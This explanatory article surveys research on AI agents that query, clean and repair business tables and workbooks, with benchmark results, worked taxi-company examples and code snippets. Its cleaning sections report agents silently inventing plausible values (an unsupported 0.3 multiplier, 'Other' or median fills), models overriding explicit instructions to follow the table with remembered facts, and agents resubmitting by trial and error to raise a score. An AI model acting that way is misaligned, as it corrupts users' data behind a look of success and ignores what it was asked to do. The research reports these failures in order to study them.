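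BI-Bench, from Hu and colleagues, is closer to ordinary office work because the agent starts with raw tables. Its 100 questions come from real dashboards made with Microsoft's Power BI software, and the projects average about 11 tables. An answer counts only if the whole result table is correct. Six text-to-SQL systems that had scored above 70% on BIRD or Spider 2.0 scored between 6% and 26% on BI-Bench.

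General-purpose models did better, especially in Python, which has ready-made commands for rearranging tables.

| Model | SQL | Python | Python with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 60% | 65% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 57% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20% | 56% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24% | 53% | 58% |

The extra tools select relevant tables, suggest how to rearrange them, and find likely joins by comparing whole columns. They helped every model in the table, but even in the best result, a third of the answers were wrong. Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 did no better than o4-mini, which is about a year older.

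The tools helped GPT-OSS-120B most, raising its SQL score from 5% to 45%. Without them, it typically stopped after three steps and didn't examine the columns it was joining. It could have written code to check those columns, so part of the benefit was that the tools got it to check them.

### When the meaning lies outside the file

Suppose a booking app keeps 15% of each taxi fare, and the taxi company's file records only what the company receives. Passengers paid $85.00 for the three rides, but the "fare" column adds up to $72.25. An agent that assumes the column records what passengers paid will report the lower total. The keys are unique, no rows are missing and every amount is plausible. Unless the file also records the commission or the full price, no check on the data can reveal the mistake.

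Several of the errors Jin and Zhu found in BIRD are of this kind. In a database of Formula 1 races, the status "+1 Lap" means a driver finished one lap behind the leader, but the reference query didn't count these drivers as finishers. Another query used enrolment from kindergarten to grade 12 to answer a question about grades 1 to 12. A model trained on a lot of text may avoid both mistakes because the meanings are public knowledge, but that training doesn't help with a term that one company's accountants use in their own way.

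Documentation can also be wrong. Bodensohn and colleagues found that SAP's customers sometimes use a standard column for a different purpose, so the official description no longer applies. One BIRD database has a column marked as useless in its notes, although the column separates schools from school districts. An agent could discover that error by listing the column's values, but this wouldn't reveal that a column of money had changed from gross to net, because the values would look the same.

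Even correct documentation doesn't always help. Bodensohn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write queries in SIGNAL, an SAP language similar to SQL. It got 7% right with brief instructions, 27% with three examples, and 20% when they added the full documentation, partly because it confused column names in the documentation with those in the question. Thinking Machines traced 24.2% of the failures in one trial to models ignoring information in the prompt. In one case the prompt defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model counted everything below 5.

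Human experts also sometimes have to look beyond the data. *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often this happens when experts map one company system to another, and how long the work takes.

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (November 2026) tested whether 15 models could discover some of a customer's requirements that had been withheld from them in a real company database project. The strongest models recovered more than 80% of the withheld requirements, and models with publicly available weights recovered about half. Only 25% of the attempts to deliver a working system met all three acceptance criteria. The project involved a single customer, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The paper recommends that a person review both the requirements and the agent's plan.

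## Can agents repair dirty data without damaging good data?

An agent that knows what every column means still has to decide which cells are wrong and what to put in them. It can do this with very little damage if a person first corrects a sample of rows and the agent tests its changes on that sample. Without a corrected sample, an agent repairs many obvious errors but also replaces doubtful values with guesses that look like real data.

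Cleaning a table can involve finding the wrong cells (error detection), replacing wrong values with correct ones (repair), and filling in missing values (imputation). Detection is easier than the other two because it only requires a yes or no for each cell. *Automatic Data Repair* (Ni, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on real data, the average F1 is above 0.85 for advanced detection methods and below 0.7 for repair methods.

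### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose the taxi company has a table of 200 rides with five columns. Of its 1,000 cells, 50 are wrong. A cleaning program changes 60 cells.

| Cells | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong, now correct | 40 |
| Wrong, changed to another wrong value | 5 |
| Wrong, left alone | 5 |
| Correct, now wrong | 15 |
| Correct, left alone | 935 |

The program's precision is 67% (40 of its 60 edits are right), its recall is 80% (it repaired 40 of the 50 errors), and its F1 is:

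2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The program has cut the number of wrong cells from 50 to 25, but 15 of those 25 are new. The company may have known about some of the old errors, and it has no reason to suspect the new ones.

Cleaning reduces the number of errors only if it repairs more cells than it spoils. Since most cells in most tables are correct, even a low rate of damage can cancel out many repairs. This program spoiled only 1.6% of the good cells. At the same rates, on a table with 10 wrong cells and about 1,000 good ones, it would repair 8 and spoil about 16, leaving about 18 errors instead of 10.

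Precision and recall can hide damage to good data. Ni and colleagues describe a table with 10 errors and a program that writes values into 100 cells. It repairs all 10 errors, writes the existing value back into 70 correct cells, and puts wrong values into 20 other correct cells. If those 70 count as correct repairs, precision is 80% and recall is 100%, yet the number of errors has doubled. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes edits that change nothing, which would lower the precision in this example to 33%.

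Ni and colleagues tested 12 repair methods on 12 datasets, using methods that predate language model cleaners. In most cases, most of the methods added more errors than they removed. One of the methods, Baran, learns to correct values from a few rows that a person has labelled. Researchers often pair Baran with Raha, which learns to find errors in a similar way, and use the two as baselines for newer systems.

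### How the cleaning systems work

In the simplest design, the model edits cells directly. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a program sends the model 20 rows at a time, and the model returns a list of corrections, each with a row, a column and a new value. The model sees only those rows, so it can't compare a value with the rest of its column. It may also replace correct values with more familiar ones. Even when told to rely on the table, commercial models changed up to 40% of the film director entries they should have left alone.

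In a second design, the model helps train a separate error detector. *ZeroED* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. For each column, the model reads some sample rows and writes short checks in Python, for instance that the hour in a flight time is between 1 and 12.
2. A program groups similar cells and picks a typical one from each group. The model labels these cells, about 5% of the data, as right or wrong.
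3. The program gives the other cells in each group the same label. It discards checks that reject most of the cells labelled right, then discards "right" labels that most of the remaining checks contradict. The model also invents extra errors, because real ones are too rare to learn from.
4. A small neural network learns from these examples and marks every cell in the table as right or wrong.

ZeroED detects errors but doesn't repair them. With the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B, its detection F1 was between 0.72 and 0.81 on six datasets, compared with 0.13 to 0.69 for Raha. But Raha had only two labelled rows to learn from, and on four of the datasets it matched ZeroED once it had somewhat more than 20.

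The results also depended heavily on the model. When Ni and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead, precision on a table of hospital records fell from 94% to 16%. That table has 20,000 cells, of which about 960 are wrong, so ZeroED would have flagged roughly 3,400 good cells as errors. A repair program that acted on those flags could damage much of that good data.

A third design, *IterClean* by Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2024), can clean the table more than once. A person first labels five rows. A detector then looks for errors, a verifier checks what it found, and a repairer proposes new values. Repeating this cycle gives the system a chance to catch errors it missed, but the model has to reread much of the table each time.

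The remaining systems have the model write a program that does the cleaning. *Data Cleaning Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and Wu, 2024) presents one of them, Cocoon. For each column, Cocoon calculates summary statistics, asks the model whether they reveal a real error, and then has it write the correction in SQL. In one table of scientific articles, 46.4% of the entries for language are "eng" and 9.5% are "English". Both are common, so a statistical test doesn't flag either, but a language model recognizes that they mean the same thing.

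Cocoon works in a fixed order, correcting typing errors before it looks at date formats and converting text to dates before it checks for out-of-range dates. A person is supposed to approve each step, although Zhang and colleagues skipped this approval in their tests.

*TabClean* (Wang, Su and colleagues, June 2026) writes its program in Python and needs more help at the start, because a person first corrects a sample of rows. Several agents then diagnose the errors, plan the repairs and write a program, which TabClean runs on the dirty version of the sample. It compares the result with the person's corrections cell by cell, reports the mistakes to the agents, and keeps the best version of the program. The finished program cleans the whole table without using the model again.

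Every change in a TabClean program has a guard, a condition that the cell must meet before the program changes it. This matters when, for example, one of the taxi fares reads "$18.50" and the others are plain numbers, all stored as text.

```python
# No guard: "$18.50" and "25.00" become "1850" and "2500"
df["fare"] = df["fare"].str.replace(r"\D", "", regex=True)

# Guard: change only fares that start with a dollar sign
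dirty = df["fare"].str.fullmatch(r"\$\d+\.\d\d")
df.loc[dirty, "fare"] = df.loc[dirty, "fare"].str[1:]
```

The first version removes every non-digit character, including the decimal point, so it multiplies every fare by 100. The second changes only one cell.

The designs differ in what they cost on a large table, and in how far a single mistake can spread.

| Design | Cost on a large table | What a person can inspect | Reach of one wrong decision |
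|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | Rises with every row | A list of separate edits | Usually one cell |
| ZeroED | Mostly the labelled sample | The checks and labels, but not the network's reasons | False alarms in many similar cells |
| IterClean | Rises with rows and rounds | Separate edits | Usually one cell, though later rounds may build on it |
| Cocoon | Rises mainly with the number of different values | SQL with comments | Every cell with that value or pattern |
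| TabClean | Almost nothing once the program exists | A Python program | Every matching cell, in this file and later ones |

Zhou and colleagues see a general move toward generated programs and other mixed designs, because having a model read every row costs too much.

### TabClean on six datasets

Wang and colleagues compared TabClean with older systems and with other language model cleaners. They ran Cocoon and IterClean with GPT-5 mini, and TabClean with a mixture of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The last three columns give the F1 of the other systems.

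| Dataset | Rows | Precision | Recall | F1 | Baran | IterClean | Cocoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Flights | 2,376 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Beers | 2,410 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Tax | 200,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Rayyan (articles) | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
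| Movies | 7,390 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

On the tax table, TabClean repaired 118,150 cells without damaging any correct ones, judging by the benchmark's answers. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can clean a large table safely.

The precision figures are slightly inflated, though, because Wang and colleagues count an edit against precision only if the cell was correct before. If a program replaces one wrong value with another, they count the cell as unrepaired, as if the program had left it alone. By that rule, the precision in the taxi example would be 40/55, or 73%, instead of 67%. Baran also has a precision of 1.00 on all six datasets.

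The comparison isn't quite even, either. TabClean learned from 110 to 369 corrected rows, while Baran had 20 and IterClean had five. The rival systems' scores are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues had reported an F1 of 0.57 to 0.97 for Cocoon on five of these datasets, where the rerun gave 0.00 to 0.59. They used a different model, Claude 3.5, and didn't count differences in capitalization or data type as errors, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Cocoon's near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence that its design doesn't work.

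Running the models for TabClean cost less than $2 on every dataset, and $0.96 on average. On the tax table, TabClean cost 8 cents, compared with $93.49 for IterClean, and took 4.42 minutes, compared with 89.8 hours for Baran. But someone also has to spend one to two hours correcting the sample, which at most wages costs far more than the models. That is worthwhile for 200,000 rows, or for a file that arrives every month in the same layout, but for a single file of 1,000 rows it means correcting 150 of them by hand.

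A smaller sample mostly led to fewer repairs, while precision stayed high. With a random 1% of the rows, average F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.77, and on the hospital table, where 1% is ten rows, it fell to 0.13. A more expensive model wasn't always better. Claude Opus 4.8, used for every agent, cost $11.63 per dataset and scored only 0.62 on the hospital table, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.93 across all six datasets for $1.39 each.

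### One wrong rule, thousands of cells

TabClean's program for the tax table removes leading zeros from ZIP codes, so 00627 becomes 627. The benchmark's clean version has no leading zeros, so each of these changes counts as a correct repair. But American ZIP codes have five digits, and 00627 is a real one in Puerto Rico. Running this program on a real mailing list would invalidate every address with a ZIP code that starts with zero.

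The guard didn't prevent this, because the rule does exactly what the corrected sample called for. A sample teaches the program its owner's conventions, including any bad ones, and the program then applies them to every row. (The same problem may affect another of TabClean's scores, since Yang and colleagues found that 94% of its credited repairs on the Rayyan table reproduced a date conversion in the reference answers.)

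But a person can find this mistake in a few minutes. The command that strips the zeros is one line, and anyone who knows about ZIP codes can delete it. If a model had edited the same cells one at a time, a reviewer would have to notice the pattern in a list of thousands of changes.

### Agents that cleaned training data

Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, gave agents more freedom by letting them inspect and change the data in Python. They put three systematic errors into each of three public tables, which covered Titanic passengers, meat consumption by country and hotel bookings. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

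A fixed program scored each cleaned table by training a prediction model on it and testing the model on clean data that the agent couldn't see. The score didn't count correct repairs. The agent could use its score to try again, up to 200,000 tokens, whereas few people who clean a spreadsheet have a score like this to guide them.

None of the agents recovered all the accuracy lost to the errors. They did best on the Titanic table, where a passenger called "Mrs." might be listed as male, so a single row is enough to reveal the error. On the hotel table, which has 100,000 rows, no agent improved the prediction model by as much as 1% under the standard limit. Two data scientists given an hour for the same job didn't improve it at all.

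The errors that the agents missed were mostly ones that show up only across many rows. In the hotel table, Bendinelli and colleagues had added 10 days to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016. Each value still looked normal, and no agent noticed the change. The agents usually began by printing the first few rows and some overall statistics, but they rarely compared one year with another, which would have taken a single line of code:

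```python
df.groupby("arrival_date_year")["lead_time"].mean()
```

Real booking times also vary from year to year, so even this comparison could only have raised a suspicion.

Some agents found an error and then repaired it badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly noticed that the figures for fish consumption in landlocked countries such as Nepal looked far too high, but it then multiplied them by 0.3, a number it had no evidence for. In the hotel table, most of the missing countries were Portugal, and the 2015 bookings showed that Portugal was the most common country. In all but one run, the agents failed to use this and typically filled the blanks with "Other". That is worse than leaving them blank, because someone who later counts the guests by country will mistake "Other" for a real answer.

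Bendinelli and colleagues also tested two kinds of hint. A weak hint gave only part of the errors' location, such as the column names, while a strong hint gave their location and some guidance on how to correct them. Both generally helped, but a weak hint sometimes lowered the score by leading an agent to make a bad change to a column it would otherwise have left alone. A user who says only that "something is wrong with the fares" takes a similar risk.

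Giving Gemini ten times as many tokens also raised its improvement on the Titanic table from 3.7% to 8.9%. Some of that gain may have come from trial and error, because the agents often submitted one version after another with little analysis in between. A higher score also doesn't prove that the repairs were right. Ni and colleagues found that a prediction model trained on dirty data sometimes does better than one trained on clean data.

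### Repairing a workshop's records

*Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how often agents leave good records alone. The team generated artificial vehicle repair logs with six kinds of error that they had seen in a Colombian company's real ones. An agent received one record at a time. It could look up the company's vehicles, the list of valid repairs and daily odometer readings, and then had to accept the record, reject it or correct one field.

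| Record | Right response | GPT-5 | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Accept | 99% | 93–99% |
| Vehicle from outside the fleet | Reject | 99% | 95–100% |
| Test of the computer system | Reject | almost 100% | 56–100% |
| Missing value | Fill it in | 100% | 1–100% |
| Typing error or invalid value | Correct it | 84% | 21–86% |
| Wrong kind of vehicle identifier | Replace it | 28% | 0–28% |
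| Wrong end date | Correct it | 0% | 0% |

The models accepted between 92.7% and 99.3% of the good records. Only one record in seven was good in this test, and the same error rates would affect a larger share of a log that is mostly good. In a log of 10,000 records with 500 bad ones, a model that mishandled 7.3% of the good records would get almost 700 of them wrong. GPT-5, at 0.7%, would get about 67 wrong. The true damage may be lower, because some of these failures could be runs in which the agent didn't submit a valid answer.

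The missing values were easy for most models because the answer was elsewhere in the record. If the component was blank, for example, the description of the work might still read "Replaced steering rack". The wrong end dates could also be corrected from the data, since the odometer showed when the vehicle was back on the road. But no model corrected any of them, and three of the six, including GPT-5, never tried to change the record. The o3-mini model similarly failed to use the evidence it had when it didn't compare the runners' start and finish times.

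Checking each record separately is also expensive. GPT-5 took about three hours to process 210 records and cost $5.86. At that rate, 200,000 records would cost about $5,600. The open model GPT-OSS-120B cost 18 cents for the same 210 records and was almost as good at filling in missing values and correcting invalid ones.

### When a repair is a guess

A repair is a guess when the available data fits more than one answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the flights table, which combines reports from many websites. For one American Airlines flight from Chicago to Phoenix, five rows give the arrival time as 10:30 p.m., four give 10:31, three give 10:28 and one gives 10:39. A program could choose the most common time, but eight of the 13 rows give a different one. Zhang and colleagues think it is better to keep all four times, because the differences indicate how reliable the times are.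 Partly as a result, Cocoon's recall on this table was only 0.42.

TabClean has an explicit rule for such cases. It repairs a cell if the correct form is obvious, as with a date in the wrong format, or if other rows or columns support the repair strongly enough. Otherwise, it leaves the cell alone or marks it for a person to check. Wang and colleagues think this is why TabClean missed almost a quarter of the errors in the hospital table, where many wrong cells contain identifiers or parts of addresses that can't be checked against the rest of the table.

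The agents in the Bendinelli study had no such rule. When o3-mini found negative room prices, it replaced them with the median of the other prices. The median is a plausible price, but probably no guest in those rows paid it. Dimidov and colleagues' agents could reject a record that was beyond repair, but they could not keep a record and ask a mechanic about one field.

None of these tests gives an agent credit for leaving a doubtful cell alone and telling the user about it, so we don't know how often agents would do so. The scoring can even encourage guesses. If the five wrong cells that the taxi program left alone are blank, and a new version fills in all five but gets only one right, F1 rises from 0.76 to 0.77 under TabClean's scoring rule. Under the stricter formula, which counts every wrong edit, it falls from 0.73 to 0.71. The company has gained one correct value, but four obvious blanks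 now hold wrong values that are harder to notice.

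## Do models clean the table or recall what they already know?

They do both. Language models are much better at repairing damaged names of real hospitals than made-up names, so their scores on public tables probably overstate how well they would clean a company's private records. Recall can also introduce errors when a model replaces a correct value with a better-known one.

### Four routes to the right value

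Most public cleaning benchmarks list things that models have read about. The Hospital, Movies and Beers tables, which researchers used to test TabClean and its rivals, contain real American hospitals, films and craft beers. Suppose a city in the hospital table reads "Bxrmxngham". A model could arrive at "Birmingham" in four ways:

- It memorised this row of the benchmark during training.
- It knows the hospital and where it is.
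- It knows how English names are usually spelled.
- It finds the undamaged city in another row about the same hospital.

The benchmark scores all four the same, but some transfer to other data better than others. Memory of the row is useless on any other table, and knowing about the hospital doesn't help with a company's own customers. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published CoRe ("Cleaning or Recalling"), a set of tests to distinguish these explanations.

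### Have models memorised the benchmarks?

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that language models had memorised many popular tables word for word and did better on tables from their training data than on newer ones. Researchers seldom check for this. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) identified only one paper on language models built for tables that explicitly addressed the problem.

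A model can also retain information about a table it can't recite. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid a fifth of the columns in a row and asked models to choose the missing values from five options. On Adult, a well-known table of census records, five models that couldn't complete any of 250 rows from memory all beat chance on the multiple-choice test. The team found signs that models had retained information about four of eight public tables, including the Titanic passenger list, the table on which Bendinelli and colleagues' cleaning agents did best.

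Beating chance is a lenient test, though, because a model that was not trained on the passenger list can still predict that a first-class passenger paid a high fare.

In a stricter test, Yang and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and six smaller models the column names and ten consecutive rows of a benchmark, then asked for the next row. On Hospital, DeepSeek correctly predicted 47% of the values that didn't appear in those rows, but many of them followed from regular patterns in the table. Once the team excluded everything a simple program could predict, DeepSeek got 3 of 144 right. The best result for any model on any table was 32 of 375. On Beers, many answers named a real beer from the right brewery that wasn't the next one in the file, so the model was recalling facts about the brewery rather than rows of the table.

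This doesn't rule out memorisation. Yang and colleagues ran this test on only one of their four commercial models, and the Adult results show that a model can fail to recite a table it has probably seen. But all four commercial models repaired new records of real hospitals and films better than the benchmark's own records. If they had memorised the answers, we would expect them to do worse on the new records, unless those happened to be easier.

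### The same errors under invented names

CoRe compares four versions of each table:

- the original benchmark
- fresh records of real hospitals, films or beers, with the same kinds of error
- a copy of the original with invented names made of English words
- a copy with names made of meaningless syllables, such as "Drikel Jouiou" for a film

The two renamed copies have errors in the same cells as the original and differ only in names, places and identifying numbers. Yang and colleagues built 21 such tables, including three sets each for Hospital and Movies to check that the results didn't depend on one random draw.

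They tested four commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.1-Sol), with reasoning switched off or set low, and four smaller, older ones. The models edited cells directly in the 20-row batches described earlier. Each batch contained 20 different hospitals, films or breweries, so a model couldn't copy an answer from another row about the same one.

A model needs outside knowledge when the table doesn't contain enough information to determine the repair. CoRe has three classes of error. The film examples come from a table that combines data from two websites, IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, and in 190 rows some entries come from the wrong site.

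| Class | Example | What the table provides |
|---|---|---|
| Locally reversible | The city column reads "San Francisco CA" and the state is blank | Everything needed for the repair |
| Constrained | A film's year reads "2014 2015 2016" | Three candidates, but no rule for choosing |
| Underdetermined | "american_ultra" stands in place of the film's IMDb number | Nothing that leads to tt3316948 |

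Even an error that looks reversible may not be. In 105 rows, a film's length is in hours and minutes instead of just minutes. Converting the units gives the benchmark's answer in only 50 of those rows, because the two websites often list different lengths.

Renaming inevitably lowers the score on the underdetermined errors. DeepSeek corrected 78 of 190 film identifiers when the films were real and none when they were invented, because an invented film's identifier is a random number that nobody could know.

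The years are more revealing because all 190 are identical in the original and renamed copies. DeepSeek chose the right year for 91% of the real films, 18% of those renamed with English words and 13% of those renamed with syllables. The other commercial models were right for 90% to 93% of the real films and 13% to 25% of the renamed ones.

Always picking the middle year would have been correct in 167 rows. DeepSeek got 173 right on the real films, so it can't simply have been doing that, and it probably remembered when many of the films came out. For invented films, it mostly wrote the first year. Choosing at random would have been right about 30% of the time, and leaving the entry alone would at least have kept all three candidate years.

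A short program does much better, whatever the films are called:

```python
# "2014 2015 2016" becomes "2015"
years = df["year"].str.split()
ranges = years.str.len() == 3
df.loc[ranges, "year"] = years[ranges].str[1]
```

Choosing the middle year is correct in 167 of 190 cases. But the model can learn this rule only from corrected examples or from someone who knows where the data came from.

### Which methods survived renaming

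In the Hospital dataset, almost every error replaces a letter or digit with an x. The table below gives the F1 scores for repairing names, places and ID numbers. The first four rows show the commercial models with no extra help.

| Method | Original | Fresh | English words | Syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
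| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, with 20 corrected rows and error locations | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Baran, with the whole table and error locations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TabClean, with the whole table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The models still detected most of the errors. DeepSeek's F1 for detecting errors in the syllable names was 0.73, but the model seldom restored the correct name. English words were easier to restore than syllables, which suggests that knowledge of spelling accounts for part of the score.

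Baran's and TabClean's scores hardly dropped because both tools had access to the whole table. Its 1,000 rows describe only 45 hospitals, so a name damaged in one row is usually intact in another. When Yang and colleagues restricted Baran to the same 20-row batches as the models, its F1 fell to about 0.3 on every version. An agent that can run code on the whole file could also look up those other rows, so the low scores for direct editing are partly due to the models seeing only 20 rows at a time.

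Searching more of the file doesn't help when each value appears only once. On the names and identifiers in Movies, Baran scored about 0.26 and TabClean between 0.00 and 0.03. TabClean's rule against guessing made it skip film identifiers that DeepSeek could recall. Errors in names and identifiers make up only about 5% of the errors in the full Movies table, so TabClean still scored 0.91 there overall.

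On Beers, where every repair changes only the format, TabClean was perfect on all four versions. Seven of the eight models also did about as well with syllable names as with real ones. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, which repaired 122 of 127 cities in the original and 82 in the syllable copy. DeepSeek repaired only 20 of the original cities, but its F1 rose to 1.00 once it had 20 corrected rows and the locations of the errors. It could separate a city from a state and apparently lacked only an indication that it should.

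GPT-6.1-Sol's high score on syllable names has a different cause. Yang and colleagues built all the names from just 24 syllables, so only one combination of syllables fits each of 95 damaged names. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, while the other commercial models restored between 8 and 12. It seems to have worked out the pattern from the table's rows, which a model could also do with an unfamiliar table.

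Real names can make progress look larger than it is. Among the smaller models, F1 on the original hospital names rose from 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.55 for the 32-billion one, but on syllable names it stayed between 0.02 and 0.04.

### When a familiar fact replaces the right value

Outside knowledge is a problem when the table is supposed to differ from the real world, as in a test database or a hypothetical plan. Yang and colleagues gave each of 57 well-known films a wrong director and scored that director as the correct answer. One row listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken* (2008), which Pierre Morel directed. The ordinary prompt told the model to clean the table and leave correct cells alone. A second prompt told it to favour the evidence in the table over real-world knowledge.

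| Model | Real director restored, ordinary prompt | Real director restored, told to follow the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

The totals include only films whose director the model could name when asked separately. When the same rows had invented titles, no model entered the real director.

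The models' behavior with the ordinary prompt is understandable, since most people who upload a list of films would be glad to have Kubrick replaced by Morel. The results with the second prompt are more worrying, because only GPT-6.1-Sol followed the instruction every time.

Less famous facts seem to pose less risk. With the ordinary prompt, no model put back the real city for more than 4% of the hospitals or 14% of the breweries.

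Models can also fall back on familiar facts when they only have to answer a question. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, altered a football database, for example by giving countries the wrong capitals and clubs the wrong stadiums. They asked 214 questions about the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4-Mini, reading the tables as text, answered every simple lookup correctly in both. On questions that linked several tables, its accuracy fell from 95% with the real facts to 85% with the altered ones. On those that also required steps such as ordering transfers by date, it fell from 77% to 58%. Wang and Liu didn't count how many wrong answers matched the real world, so some errors may have other causes.

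Running code should prevent most of these mistakes, because a database query returns whatever value is stored. It offers less protection in cleaning, where the model has to use its own knowledge to judge which values are wrong before it writes the program. By contrast, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a supplied text 94% to 100% of the time when nothing in the prompt called on what they already knew.

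What models learned in training can also affect the code they write. Bodensohn and colleagues were surprised by how strongly models relied on that knowledge, even when the prompt included documentation and examples for SAP's own query language.

### When the reference answers are wrong

In Rayyan, the table of medical articles, many of the reference answers are themselves the product of spreadsheet conversions.

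| Column | Value to repair | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1/1/13 | 1/13/01 |
| Pages | 70-6 | Jun-70 |
| Journal number (ISSN) | Mar-22 | 22-Mar |

The "repair" rearranges the parts of the date and appears to change 2013 to 2001. The entry "70-6" is a common short form for pages 70 to 76, but the reference turns it into a month. Similar conversions turned gene symbols into dates, but here a program gets credit for making them.

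Dates account for 722 of the table's 948 supposed errors. Yang and colleagues looked up a sample in PubMed, a database of medical research, and found a match for 44 of the dates. For those 44, the year was right in 42 of the values labeled dirty and wrong in 43 of the reference answers. The benchmark doesn't document what its date column means, but it would be odd for the supposedly dirty values to match the publication year so often by accident.

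The journal number really is damaged, apparently because a spreadsheet read 0003-3022 as March of the year 3022 and displayed it as "Mar-22". DeepSeek restored 0003-3022, which matches PubMed, but got no credit because the reference answer is "22-Mar".

DeepSeek's F1 on Rayyan was 0.002. Wang and colleagues measured TabClean's at 0.92, and Yang and colleagues got 0.71 when they rescored its output. All but 27 of the 461 repairs credited to TabClean in the rescoring were date conversions. TabClean had learned the conversion from its corrected sample, while DeepSeek had no sample. Most of the gap between them therefore reflects TabClean's access to examples of the faulty convention.

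A model's outside knowledge can also be right when the benchmark's reference data is wrong. The Hospital benchmark places Helen Keller Memorial Hospital in Jefferson County, Alabama, but the hospital is in Sheffield, which is in Colbert County. Three commercial models corrected some of these cells, and the scoring counted the corrections as damage.

### What to expect on private data

Scores on renamed tables are probably a better guide to private data than scores on the originals, but they may understate how well models would do. Renaming removes useful clues as well as familiarity. In a real address list, a ZIP code narrows down the city, and a model can use that to repair a damaged name. Yang and colleagues replaced the ZIP codes and phone numbers with random digits, which removed those links. A company's customer data would still contain such clues, because customers live in real cities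 and mostly have names that follow familiar spelling.

The fresh records don't settle whether models clean the table or recall what they already know, because the hospitals and films in them are familiar. Of the 34 hospitals in the fresh table, 33 are also in the original, and each of the fresh films has at least 1,000 votes on IMDb. CoRe also doesn't cover Claude or Gemini models, or tables in languages other than English.

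In the taxi company's files, a model could use general knowledge to repair the pickup point "Brxadway". But "Pxterson" could be Peterson or Paterson, and only the company's list of drivers can show which is right. A damaged driver number is even harder to repair. In the syllable version of Hospital, the best commercial model restored 11 of 97 damaged numbers.

For cases like these, Yang and colleagues recommend giving the model a list of candidates or a source it can search. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that such lookups will matter most for companies' internal data, which may contain names missing from a model's training data.

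An older result suggests how much a company can gain by writing down what it knows. In *Mind the Data Gap*, Kayali, Wenz and colleagues (2024) had models from 2023 label columns in the private event tables described earlier. F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when the prompt arranged the labels from general to specific, with "location" above "ZIP code", for example, but the scoring for that prompt also accepted some near misses.

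## Can agents build and debug business workbooks?

Agents can fill in most of a complex workbook correctly, but they usually leave a mistake somewhere in it. In one test from early 2026, the best model got 90% of the cells right in financial models but got only 34% of the files entirely right, and it fully repaired 12% of faulty workbooks. Newer models do better on other tests, but the top model in October 2026 still failed about a third of the checks on numbers when it built a spreadsheet model from scratch.

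### What a workbook adds to a table

Unlike most cells in a table, which record facts, many cells in a business workbook calculate a value from other cells, often on another sheet. For example, the taxi company might keep its assumptions for next year on one sheet and its forecast on another.

| Cell | Item | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions!B1 | Rides | 5000 | 5,000 |
| Assumptions!B2 | Average fare | 24 | $24 |
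| Assumptions!B3 | Booking app's commission | 15% | 15% |
| Assumptions!B4 | Other costs | 90000 | $90,000 |
| Assumptions!B5 | Tax rate | 25% | 25% |
| Forecast!B1 | Total fares | =Assumptions!B1*Assumptions!B2 | $120,000 |
| Forecast!B2 | Commission | =B1*Assumptions!B3 | $18,000 |
| Forecast!B3 | Profit before tax | =B1-B2-Assumptions!B4 | $12,000 |
| Forecast!B4 | Tax | =B3*Assumptions!B5 | $3,000 |
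| Forecast!B5 | Profit after tax | =B3-B4 | $9,000 |

The last figure depends on all nine cells above it, so a mistake in any of them can make it wrong.

Workbooks also follow conventions. Financial analysts often use blue type for typed-in numbers, black for formulas and green for links to other sheets, so that a reader can see which cells are safe to change.

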